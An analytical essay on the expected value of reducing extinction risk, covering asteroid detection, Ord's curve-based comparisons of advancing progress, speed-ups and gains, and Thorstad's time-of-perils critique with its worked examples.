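Searching first also saves money on defenses. An earlier version (2019) of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* relied on an estimate that spending $20 billion on asteroid defense would save 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 per year. If a government waits to build the defense until astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit Earth, it will probably never have to pay for it. With a 1-in-5,000 chance of being needed, a $20 billion defense has an expected cost of $4 million, as long as the warning comes early enough to build it.

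The 5% in these estimates covers everything people might do with a warning, and Newberry calls it a placeholder, since nobody has ever averted an impact. NASA launched the Double Asteroid Redirection Test in 2021, and Space Insider's *NASA Awards SpaceX Launch Contract for NEO Surveyor Mission* credits it with demonstrating that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid. That is a good reason to raise the 5% for small asteroids found years ahead, but a much weaker one for those that might cause extinction. An asteroid 10 km across has about 360,000 times the volume of one 140 meters across. According to SpaceNews, a National Research Council committee concluded that, with enough warning, the available methods could deal with all but the most energetic objects. A 10 km asteroid would be among those exceptions.

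Thorstad notes the worry that deflection technology could be a greater threat than the asteroids, since a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one toward it.

### Funding a field on its record

A donor who ranked causes by their past results could wrongly choose the asteroid survey over pandemic prevention. On their main population estimate, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics would save about 200 million lives. That is less than the asteroid survey's record of 500 million, but nearly 700 times the 300,000 lives that the next $100 spent on finding large asteroids would save. The pandemic figure is much less certain, but the ranking would reverse only if it were several hundred times too high.

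The survey's return fell because there were only so many large asteroids to find, and astronomers found almost all of them. In a young science, by contrast, one discovery may make the next one easier, so a good record may be a reason to spend more. Even a steep fall in returns is not enough reason to stop. On the main population estimate, further asteroid searching still saves about 12 million times as many lives per dollar as malaria nets.

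The record does show that astronomers can find asteroids and calculate their orbits at a reasonable cost, which should make donors more confident that NEO Surveyor will work. But the value of finding 140-meter asteroids depends on how often they strike, how many people live where they land, and whether those people could be evacuated in time. The search for much larger asteroids provides little evidence about any of this.

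## Four small changes to humanity's whole future

The case for the asteroid survey rests on multiplying a tiny cut in the risk of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. People might also improve that future in other ways, such as bringing progress forward or passing on better values. The philosopher Toby Ord compares these options by treating each as a small change to a single curve. The comparison requires only four numbers from the curve, not its full shape.

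### The curve and the area beneath it

The height of the curve, v(t), is the value of humanity per year at time t. For a classical utilitarian, that is all the happiness at that time minus all the suffering, but v(t) can also include knowledge, art or the natural world. Time runs from the present, t = 0, to the end of humanity, t = τ. The present height is v₀, the height at the end is vₑ and the average height is v̄. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

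V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Suppose that humanity lasts another million years, and that a year's value is 1 now, averages 8 over that time, and is 10 at the end. The future is then worth 8 million years as good as this one. One curve that fits these numbers climbs steadily from 1 to 10 over about 444,000 years and then stays at 10, but many others fit too.

The next century is worth about 100, so the whole future is worth 80,000 times as much. A factor of 8 comes from better years and a factor of 10,000 from the number of centuries. Ord thinks each factor could be a billion or more. Those 10,000 centuries are roughly the lifespan of a typical species, but the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and people who settled around other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that.

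### What the area leaves out

Measuring the future by the area under a curve assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity that can be added up. It also assumes that value is separable over time, meaning that each part of it belongs to a particular date and the total is the sum over all dates. The total view in population ethics, on which every extra happy life makes the world better, fits these assumptions. So does a view that adds up, over time, the average wellbeing of the people alive at each moment. A view based on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not fit, because a new generation's effect on that average depends on how well all the others lived. The curve also leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break.

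Ord does not discount future value. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations will probably be richer, but these reasons do not apply to value itself. In experiments, people choosing benefits for others are roughly indifferent to when the benefits arrive. The risk that humanity dies out early is a better reason to give later years less weight, but an analyst can account for it by assigning probabilities to shorter and longer curves. To keep the total from becoming infinite, Ord considers only futures that end at some point.

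The value of a permanent benefit depends heavily on the discount rate. A benefit of 0.01 a year is worth 10,000 over a million years without discounting, but about 1 at a discount rate of 1% a year.

### Reaching everything a year earlier

A burst of faster progress might put every part of civilization, from medicine to moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been, after which progress returns to its usual pace and the lead stays at one year. Ord calls this an *advancement*. It shifts the whole curve left by δt, here one year, so the new curve is v(t + δt).

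We can find its value by dividing the area under the curve into pieces. Let A be the area for the coming year, B the area from then until the end date τ, and C the area for the year that would have followed τ if humanity had survived. By default, humanity gets A + B.

If the end date stays fixed, humanity skips A and gains C. The change is C − A, or approximately

(vₑ − v₀) × δt = (10 − 1) × 1 = +9

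If the end date moves forward by a year along with everything else, humanity skips A and gets nothing in return. The change is −A, or approximately

−v₀ × δt = −1

The middle of the curve cancels out in both cases. On the steadily climbing curve, a one-year lead adds about 0.00002 to the value of each year of the climb, and 444,000 such years add up to 9. The total is also 9 for a curve with several peaks and collapses, or for a future that lasts a billion years, as long as the curve starts at 1 and ends at 10. The formulas treat A and C as rectangles, which is accurate to within 5% if the value of humanity changes by less than 5% a year.

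A year is a very large advancement. Ord guesses that it might take about a year of work by everybody alive, and that even a very well-placed project would advance humanity by days. With a fixed end date, one day is worth about 0.025. But in comments on the chapter, MacAskill points out that some events could set humanity back much further. A collapse to pre-industrial technology might set it back thousands of years in expectation, and a long stagnation might set it back hundreds or thousands. Preventing a delay is worth as much as an advancement of the same length, so preventing a 1,000-year delay would be worth about 9,000 if the end date is fixed.

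### Moving through history faster

An advancement gives humanity a constant lead, while a *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster by a factor γ, so the lead keeps growing. The new curve is v(γt). With γ = 1.001, humanity is one year ahead after a thousand years and about a thousand years ahead by the end.

The original million years of history now fit into 999,001 years, still with an average value of 8. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends the remaining 999 years at about the final value of 10. Compared with 999 more years at the average, that is a gain of 2 a year:

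(vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ ≈ 2 × 999 = +1,998

If the end date moves, those 999 years disappear, and humanity passes through every stage of its history with a little less time in each:

−v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ ≈ −8 × 999 = −7,992

With a fixed end date, an advancement is good if the end of history is better than the present, but a speed-up is good only if the end is better than the average. If humanity declined to a value of 5 in its last years while the average stayed at 8, the one-year advancement would still be worth +4, but the speed-up would lose about 3,000.

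MacAskill doubts that anyone could cause a speed-up across the whole future unless that future is short. Value will probably level off or run into a physical limit, such as how fast people can settle other stars. The speed-up would then only have brought humanity to that point sooner, which is an advancement. For example, a 0.1% speed-up that lasts 1,000 years puts humanity one year ahead, which is worth 9.

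The loss from an earlier end date also depends on value accruing year by year. If a civilization instead lives on a fixed stock of energy, and each unit yields the same value whenever it is used, MacAskill notes that going through history faster would leave the total value unchanged, even if the end came sooner.

### Raising the curve

A *gain* lifts every future year by the same amount, δv. Its value is that amount multiplied by the duration of the future:

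δv × τ = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = +10,000

Saving a species, an ecosystem or a work of art from permanent destruction is a gain if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. A fixed improvement in the lives of a population that never grows is also a gain. But if pandas are valuable mainly because people enjoy seeing them, saving them does more good as the population increases, so it is not a gain in this sense.

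A benefit that grows in step with everything else is an *enhancement*. It multiplies the height of the curve by a factor γ, as better health, better institutions or a better understanding of morality might do. An enhancement of 0.1% is worth

(γ − 1) × v̄ × τ = 0.001 × 8 × 1,000,000 = +8,000

This enhancement adds 0.001 to the coming year, a tenth of what the gain adds. When humanity reaches a value of 10, the two add the same amount.

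### Surviving the near term

Ord places all the risk of existential catastrophe at the start of the curve, rather than having it recur every century, and gives the future after a catastrophe a value of zero. If a project raises humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the present era from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the future rises from 6.4 million to 6.48 million, a difference of 80,000.

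Ord writes the same change as a ratio. The chance of survival rises by a factor of 81/80, or 1.0125, so its value is

(1.0125 − 1) × v̄ × τ = +100,000

The larger figure is the right one to compare with the other changes, because their values also assume that humanity survives. Multiplying all the values by the 80% chance of survival would reduce 100,000, 10,000 and 9 to 80,000, 8,000 and 7.2, leaving the ratios the same. Setting the value after a catastrophe to zero also makes little difference, since the benefit would still be 90,000 if a tenth of the value remained.

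| Change | Value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, fixed end date | (vₑ − v₀) × δt | +9 |
| Advancement of one year, moving end date | −v₀ × δt | −1 |
| Speed-up of 0.1%, fixed end date | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | +1,998 |
| Speed-up of 0.1%, moving end date | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −7,992 |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | δv × τ | +10,000 |
| Enhancement of 0.1% | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | +8,000 |
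| Survival raised from 80% to 81% | (81/80 − 1) × v̄ × τ | +100,000 |

### Comparing the changes

The ranking in the table depends on the size of each change, and the sizes are arbitrary. A gain of 0.001 a year would be worth less than the enhancement. The table also leaves out costs, so a donor cannot use it to decide what to fund. The formulas are more useful for showing how each value depends on guesses about the future. If humanity lasts a billion years instead of a million, the gain, the enhancement and the better chance of survival all become a thousand times more valuable, but the advancement is still worth 9. If the average and final values are ten times higher, the enhancement and the better chance of survival become ten times more valuable, while the gain stays at 10,000.

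Some comparisons do not require a guess about how long humanity will last. An enhancement is worth more than a gain whenever it raises value by a larger percentage than the gain raises average value. Here the enhancement is 0.1% and the gain is 0.01 on an average of 8, or 0.125%, so the gain is worth more however long humanity lasts.

Comparing an advancement with a better chance of survival requires knowing how long humanity's future will last. In the example, one year is a millionth of that future, so a one-year advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.00009%. Ord expects the change in survival to be much easier to achieve. That is plausible, since a few people might reduce a neglected risk but could hardly advance all of civilization by a year.

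Advancements are worth much more if value grows exponentially until the end. At 2% a year, being one year ahead makes every future year 2% better, more than the 1.25% gained by raising the chance of survival to 81%. Ord considers this kind of growth unlikely over such long periods. If people spread through space in all directions, value might instead grow with the cube of time. The final year would then be four times as good as the average one, and a one-year advancement would add only four millionths to the value of a million-year future.

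MacAskill replies that even a small chance of endless exponential growth could dominate the calculation, because the total would be so large. But he dislikes this argument because it makes what people should do depend on extremely small probabilities.

### Inventions that would have come later

Each formula compares the new curve with what would have happened by default, so a change has its full value only if it would never have happened otherwise. Suppose an invention makes progress permanently 0.1% faster. If nobody else would ever have made it, it is worth 1,998 with a fixed end date. If someone else would have made it 100 years later, it is only an advancement of about a tenth of a year, worth 0.9.

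Ord applies this test to three famous cases. Farming greatly accelerated history, but people in at least five parts of the world developed it independently, so any single group of early farmers changed, at most, when farming began. Scholars disagree about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it had not started the way it did. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, which makes it a better candidate for a speed-up that might not otherwise have happened. But its single appearance is weak evidence, because once an alphabet existed, other peoples could copy it and had less reason to invent their own.

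Scientific discoveries may usually be more like farming. Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, suggests that researchers could probably find nature's small set of universal regularities by many different paths. Inventors can also survey what is possible far better than biological evolution, so they are less likely to miss a useful idea permanently.

Gains and enhancements face the same difficulty. If the 0.1% enhancement would have come 500 years later anyway, it is worth about 0.5 instead of 8,000, because it improves only the next 500 years, when value is still close to 1. Ord thinks enhancements are most likely to pass the test when values are about to become locked in. MacAskill argues that later generations might also never make an improvement because they do not want it. For example, a society that cares only about satisfying preferences may never choose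 to maximize happiness, even if happiness is what matters.

Reducing existential risk passes this test more easily, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. But irreversibility guarantees only that the loss would last. Someone else might have prevented the same catastrophe anyway, just as other astronomers might have found the same asteroids.

Some changes fade even if nobody would have made them later. Ord represents this with a decay curve, which starts at 1 and falls as the effect wears off. In a simpler version, the effect keeps its full strength until a certain date and then vanishes. A gain of 0.01 a year that vanishes after 1,000 years is worth 10, instead of the 10,000 it would be worth if it never faded. Ord calls a change lasting if it persists on the scale of humanity's whole future. The rough threshold is a tenth of that future, which is 100,000 years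 in the example.

A temporary advancement can be better than a permanent one. If humanity keeps its one-year lead until value reaches 4 and then loses it, the advancement is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The end date no longer matters, because humanity returns to its original path long before then. The best time to lose the lead is at humanity's peak, because a lead during a long decline makes each year worse.

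### Is faster progress good at all?

Economists often treat faster progress as a lasting benefit, because life keeps improving and getting each improvement sooner leaves people better off from then on. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that this reasoning is incomplete because it ignores how humanity will end. If the cause is an asteroid or the Sun burning out, faster progress does not change the date. If humanity destroys itself with a weapon it has yet to invent, uses up its resources or collapses under accumulated bureaucracy, faster progress may bring the end closer. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, since the listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

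Historical evidence that progress has made people freer, richer and longer-lived is not enough to settle the matter, because it does not show whether progress has also shortened humanity's future. Ord thinks economists have missed the problem partly because their models often run forever, so there is always another, better year to replace the one that people skip.

Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, and the numbers even favor it if the two kinds of ending are the only issue. Let p be the chance that the end date is fixed. The expected value of a one-year advancement in the example is

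9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

This is positive if p is above 10%. With even odds, the advancement is worth +4. If the present were bad enough, the advancement would be worth having whether the end date moved or stayed fixed. For instance, if the suffering of farmed animals made the current year worth −1, skipping that year would be worth +1 with a moving end date and +11 with a fixed one.

In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a thread on the Progress Forum, a commenter objects that the argument seems to assume a discount rate of zero. A positive rate restores the case for faster progress. At 1% a year, losing a final year a million years from now has almost no weight, so on the steadily climbing curve the advancement is worth about +0.002 with either kind of end date. Ord answers that progress would then be good only because society cares so little about the people at the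 end, which is a much weaker argument for it than its supporters want.

The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts zero discounting but argues that futures with a fixed end date probably contain most of the value. A humanity that survives until some outside event ends it has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had a long time to grow, so an extra year at the end could be worth far more than 10. The post also gives a counterexample in which self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely, but futures with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable. Ord's formula, though, doesn't depend on the total value of each future. When faster progress brings the end date forward, humanity loses one year at today's value, however good the future would have been. Even if self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely, faster progress is worthwhile if the final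 year in a fixed-end future is more than 16 times as good as this one, which would be easy to achieve if humanity ever settles other planets.

A more serious objection in the same post is that haste may cause carelessness and so make a self-inflicted ending more likely. In the example, the whole future is worth 8 million and advancing progress by a year adds 9, so the benefit would be cancelled if the advance also raised the chance of an early catastrophe by a little over one in a million.

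### Skipping some of the danger

Faster progress could instead lower the chance of catastrophe. Some dangers last only as long as a stage of development, so passing through that stage faster leaves less time for something to go wrong. Ord's moving-end case doesn't include this effect, because he assumes that every danger comes a year earlier and that humanity still faces all of it. Suppose that humanity faces 20 dangerous years with a 1% risk of extinction in each, followed by safety. The chance of survival is 81.8%. If a leap forward removes one of the dangerous years, the chance rises to 82.6%, which adds about 66,000 to the expected value of the future, a far larger effect than the +9 and −1.

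*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this idea in an economic model. The risk in each year depends on the level of technology, and the chance of surviving forever depends on the total area under the curve of yearly risk. A leap forward in technology removes part of that area. If technology eventually makes the world safe, the leap raises the chance of survival, even when it makes the next few years more dangerous. If technology never makes the world safe, a catastrophe is certain eventually, so the leap cannot make one more likely. Standing still is the worst option in this model, because humanity would face the same yearly risk until a catastrophe happened.

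The argument about a world that never becomes safe is weaker than it looks, because a leap forward can change when the catastrophe happens, even though the chance of surviving forever is zero either way. If technology keeps making the world more dangerous, a leap forward raises the risk in every later year and shortens humanity's expected lifespan, which counts as a loss on Ord's curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect eventual safety. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption to reduce risk. Under sensible policy, risk can first rise with technology and then fall, as some have thought pollution does with economic growth. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes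 risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Some risks come from inventing something, not from living with it afterward. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of killing everyone, doing the experiments a year earlier leaves the total risk unchanged. Progress might also protect humanity from natural disasters, but Ord notes that there is little such risk to remove. One estimate puts natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. Even so, avoiding one year of risk at that upper limit would be worth about 9 in the example, as much as the advancement itself.

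The result also requires every field to advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a world in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast dangerous technology develops. Speeding up the technology alone can then turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Real projects always advance some fields more than others, so Ord suggests promoting particular kinds of progress, such as better institutions and moral understanding. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would help, then advancing only the other parts must be more harmful than advancing everything.

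*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) roughly estimates a 25% chance that experts who fear a coming period of great danger are right, a 50% chance that science can still affect when that period begins, and a 50% chance that science cannot speed humanity through to safety. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science brings the danger closer without bringing safety closer. The report describes its numbers as more like thought experiments and recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. But a 6% chance of harm still matters when the possible loss is the whole future. In the worked example, if faster science in that case raised the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about 50, more than five times the benefit of a one-year advancement.

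## Lowering the risk of extinction for one century

In Ord's examples, humanity faces all its risk of catastrophe near the start, so getting through the present era secures the whole future. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, surviving the present brings only a few more centuries on average. The value of lowering today's risk therefore depends mainly on how dangerous we predict later centuries will be.

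### When the risk never falls

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) builds on a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, v. The century in which humanity goes extinct and all later centuries have no value.

The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

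V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

A shortcut gives the same answer. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospect again, so V = (1 − r)(v + V). Solving for V gives V = v(1 − r)/r, so surviving this century is worth v + V = v/r.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of survival rises by fr, so the project adds

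fr × v/r = fv

The risk cancels out, as two examples confirm:

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4v | 49v |
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 50v |
| Rise in the chance of survival if the risk halves | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Value of halving this century's risk | 0.5v | 0.5v |

When the risk of extinction is higher, a project can remove more of it, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century. A project that removes a trillionth of that risk therefore adds a trillionth of v, or about a hundredth of a life if 10 billion people live in a century. Lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

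Removing one percentage point of risk does less good when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Thorstad's blog summary of the argument, *High Risk, Low Reward*, concludes that people who stress how high the risk is may be helping their opponents. But one point out of 20 is probably easier to remove than one out of 2, which offsets some of the difference.

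If the project permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, it would add only 5v, because humanity would still face a 10% risk every century.

### When only this century is dangerous

Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Halving this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but this is now worth 100v, 200 times as much as before, because the baseline risk in later centuries is lower.

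The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous stage the "time of perils". The name now stands for the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is high today but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad's formula gives the value of halving this century's risk for different forecasts, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century:

| Number of dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
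|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 | 2v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 | 0.6v | 2v | 15v |
| 50 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy the time that remains.

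### Will the danger pass?

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and that greater wisdom could make it safe. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how such gradual improvements could cut the risk a hundredfold or more. For instance, if the world united, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. This objection assumes that safety increases in proportion to concern. But some dangers may disappear once governments care enough to agree on a ban, though later generations would have to keep enforcing it.

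Growing wealth is another possible route to safety, because richer people should spend more on staying alive. Thorstad considers this argument, in the form Aschenbrenner gave it in 2020, one of the best for the hypothesis but raises three objections:

- Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology.
- Safety research can create dangers of its own, as with methods for deflecting asteroids.
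- The result requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, and each country would rather leave the cost to others.

The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner ties risk to technology, which answers the objection about consumption. The other two objections still apply. The objection about spending too little seems the more serious, since people who fear extinction also think governments neglect the risk today.

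Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive an engineered pandemic or a hostile artificial intelligence that had overcome everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because a disaster would take years to reach them, but they probably won't exist for millennia. Ten or twenty more centuries at a 20% risk per century would remove most of the benefit (see the table above).

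Thorstad leaves out the possibility that artificial intelligence ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system that manages every other risk. This is a large omission, because some critics regard AI as the main reason to believe the hypothesis. The argument from AI also differs from those about wisdom and wealth, since a single invention could change the risk abruptly.

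Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's paper, debate how the risk of extinction should be expected to change, without assuming any particular mechanism. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk cannot have been high for most of that time. If it is high now, it has risen recently, and one commenter sees no reason to think it is much more likely to stay high than to fall again. Another replies that it would stay high for a long time if it follows a steady trend, changes only in rare jumps or oscillates slowly. The first commenter then concedes that this reasoning might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence against a short time of perils, but no more.

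### Not knowing how dangerous later centuries will be

Ord does not accept the simple model's assumption that later risk is constant. He expects humanity to become much safer if it survives the present era. In *The discount rate is not zero*, a commenter puts the chance of reaching a stable, safe state above 50% and believes that Ord does too. At those odds, the expected length of the future is more than half what it would be if safety were certain, which is a small difference on a logarithmic scale.

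An analyst who is unsure about later risk should average the values of the possible futures, not the risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 50% chance that it stays at 20%. Halving the present risk is worth 100v in the first case and 0.5v in the second, or about 50v on average. Averaging the two risks instead gives a later risk of about 10% and a value of only 1v. That forecast is wrong because humanity is unlikely to survive long if the risk stays at 20%. After 100 centuries, it has about a 72% chance of still existing in the first case and almost none in the second. The economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about discount rates, arguing that the lowest plausible rate mostly determines how much to discount the distant future.

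Thorstad concluded in 2022 that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". Even if there is only a 10% chance that it is true, halving the present risk is worth about 10v, or 20 times the constant-risk figure. At 0.1%, the value drops to 0.6v, and the hypothesis hardly matters. The largest estimates come from small chances that later risk is extremely low. A 1% chance that it is one in a million per century would alone contribute 1,000v, though nobody has good evidence for or against a risk that low.

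Ignorance about the risk does not always imply an enormous future. Suppose the risk is the same in every century but could equally well have any value from 0 to 100%. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). The expected value summed over all centuries is infinite, but the first million years contribute only about 9v.

### Growing value and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. If the risk stays at 20% per century and the nth century from now is worth n times as much as this one, halving this century's risk is worth 2.5v. It is worth about 22v if value grows with the square of n and 300v if it grows with the cube. Growth can therefore raise the value of reducing present risk as much as a safer future can, but only if it starts soon, because at a 20% risk humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving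 ten centuries. Cubic growth would require people to begin settling space in every direction almost immediately.

If value grew by 25% per century, or about 0.22% per year, the growth would fully offset a 20% risk of extinction per century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. At 2.1% growth a year, average income would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Having a million times as much money also doesn't make a person a million times better off.

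Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model by dividing time into years and varying how long an action keeps the risk down. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. Counting only the next 10,000 years, the world is expected to last 5,117 years. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of reaching any later date by about 0.56%, which adds 28.6 years like the present one to the expected total.

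Muñoz Morán then considers a much smaller action, which cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level. With a time of perils and constant yearly value, the action adds about 3 days if it lasts 5 years, 32 days if it lasts 50 years and 76 days if it lasts 500. The gains slow because the danger has mostly passed by the later years. A second dangerous period far in the future lowers the value of the five-year action by about a fifth. Growth in yearly value has a far larger effect, since the same five-year action adds 11 months if value grows linearly and almost 55,000 years if it grows with the cube of time.

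Muñoz Morán thinks few actions are likely to lower the risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else may take a similar step. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* makes the stronger claim that the benefits themselves fade, as those of health programs seem to. The comparison with health programs is weak because, if an action does prevent extinction, its benefit lasts until something else kills everyone.

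Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected future is finite in all the scenarios studied, as long as the risk never falls toward zero. Even a constant later risk of 0.01% a year leaves humanity less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years, so the very long futures that make extinction seem so bad add almost nothing to these estimates.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Thorstad accuses writers on extinction of three mistakes, including confusing cumulative risk with the risk in each century. Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for the next billion years, or 10¹⁶ people in all. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

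The calculation is correct if "risk" means the chance of extinction at any time in those billion years. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long under a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many of these writers estimate for this century. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction in total risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that people today cannot control.

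The best reply is that the risk may not be constant. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"* argues for giving a serious chance to extinction becoming extremely unlikely. If humanity has a 10% chance of lasting a billion years once it survives this century, then lowering this century's risk by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is enough to save Bostrom's 100 million lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. Thorstad is right that writers should say which risk they mean, but the distinction barely changes the result if lasting safety is reasonably likely.

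### The other dangers

A program that prevents a deadly pandemic does not protect humanity from nuclear war. Thorstad argues that analysts who leave out this background risk overestimate the benefit of removing any one danger. The researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion program that cuts the biological risk of extinction by 1% of its level, in a world where 10 billion people would otherwise live for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, the cost of each year of life saved depends on the forecast:

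| Forecast | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Humanity otherwise lasts a million years | $0.125 |
| Total risk stays at 20% per century, and the program works forever | $50 |
| Total risk stays at 20% per century, and the program works for one century | $250 |
| Total risk is 20% this century and 0.1% later, and the program works for one century | $1.25 |

The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. If the program works for only one century, including background risk makes it less cost-effective than those charities, but it becomes far more cost-effective again if later centuries are safer. Thorstad's correction is therefore sound, but its size depends on the time of perils hypothesis. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that even a constant risk may be much lower than 20% per century. Any given cut in the chance of extinction would be worth 20 times as much at a risk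 of 1% as at 20%.

Like the forecast, the estimate of biological risk is a weak point. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate is 1.6 in a million per century. A year of life would then cost $3.1 million if the total risk stayed at 20%, and about $16,000 even if later centuries were safe.

### How many people there will be

The remaining mistake is to assume that the population will reach the largest size its environment can support. MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people per century living on Earth for 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ in all. But in much of the world, women now have fewer than two children on average. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

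Faster population growth in space would not remove the problem. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares a $1 million effort to prevent extinction with a health program that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. If people spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is better as long as the later risk is below 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the limit falls to about 0.15%.

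Critics reply that even a small chance of a huge population makes the expected number of future lives very large. If MacAskill's figure has a 1% chance of being right, it contributes 5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives, over 10,000 times the demographers' total. Groups that have many children may also make up a growing share of humanity. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling even in those groups and that children often don't follow their parents' habits. This is good evidence about the next few centuries but weak evidence about the next million years.

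Preventing extinction would remain valuable even if the low projection were right. With 30 billion people still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 30,000 lives in expectation, worth about $150 million at $5,000 per life.

### Smaller disasters that may also last forever

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden question whether the population would recover. They accept that future lives matter as much as present ones and ask how a disaster would change the number of children people have.

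The answer depends on what limits the size of families:

- If it is culture, the survivors of a war that killed half of humanity would have the same number of children as before, and the population would stay at half its baseline forever.
- If it is land and other natural resources, each survivor would have more of them, families would grow and the population would recover. But permanently expanding those resources would then raise the population forever, just as preventing extinction does.
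- If parents weigh the cost of children against their income, scarce labor would raise wages. People could afford more children, but would also lose more pay by taking time to raise them. The population could recover partly or shrink further.

If a war kills half the people and destroys half the factories and buildings, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. As long as natural resources don't limit the population, wages stay the same, so people have families of the same size and the population remains at half its baseline. This result doesn't depend on the details of how parents decide how many children to have.

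Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by dividing the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. The ratio is 1 for extinction, because both shares are 100%. It is also 1 for a war that permanently halves the population, because both shares are 50%. They assume that governments already divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. If the last $1 million spent against extinction lowers its chance by one in a million, the last $1 million spent against the halving war must lower its chance by two in a million. Each sum therefore saves an expected millionth of future lives.

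The assumption about governments is doubtful. If they do too little to prevent extinction even when only present lives are counted, preventing it is still the better use of an extra dollar. But the argument shows that extinction is not the only disaster that could reduce every later generation.

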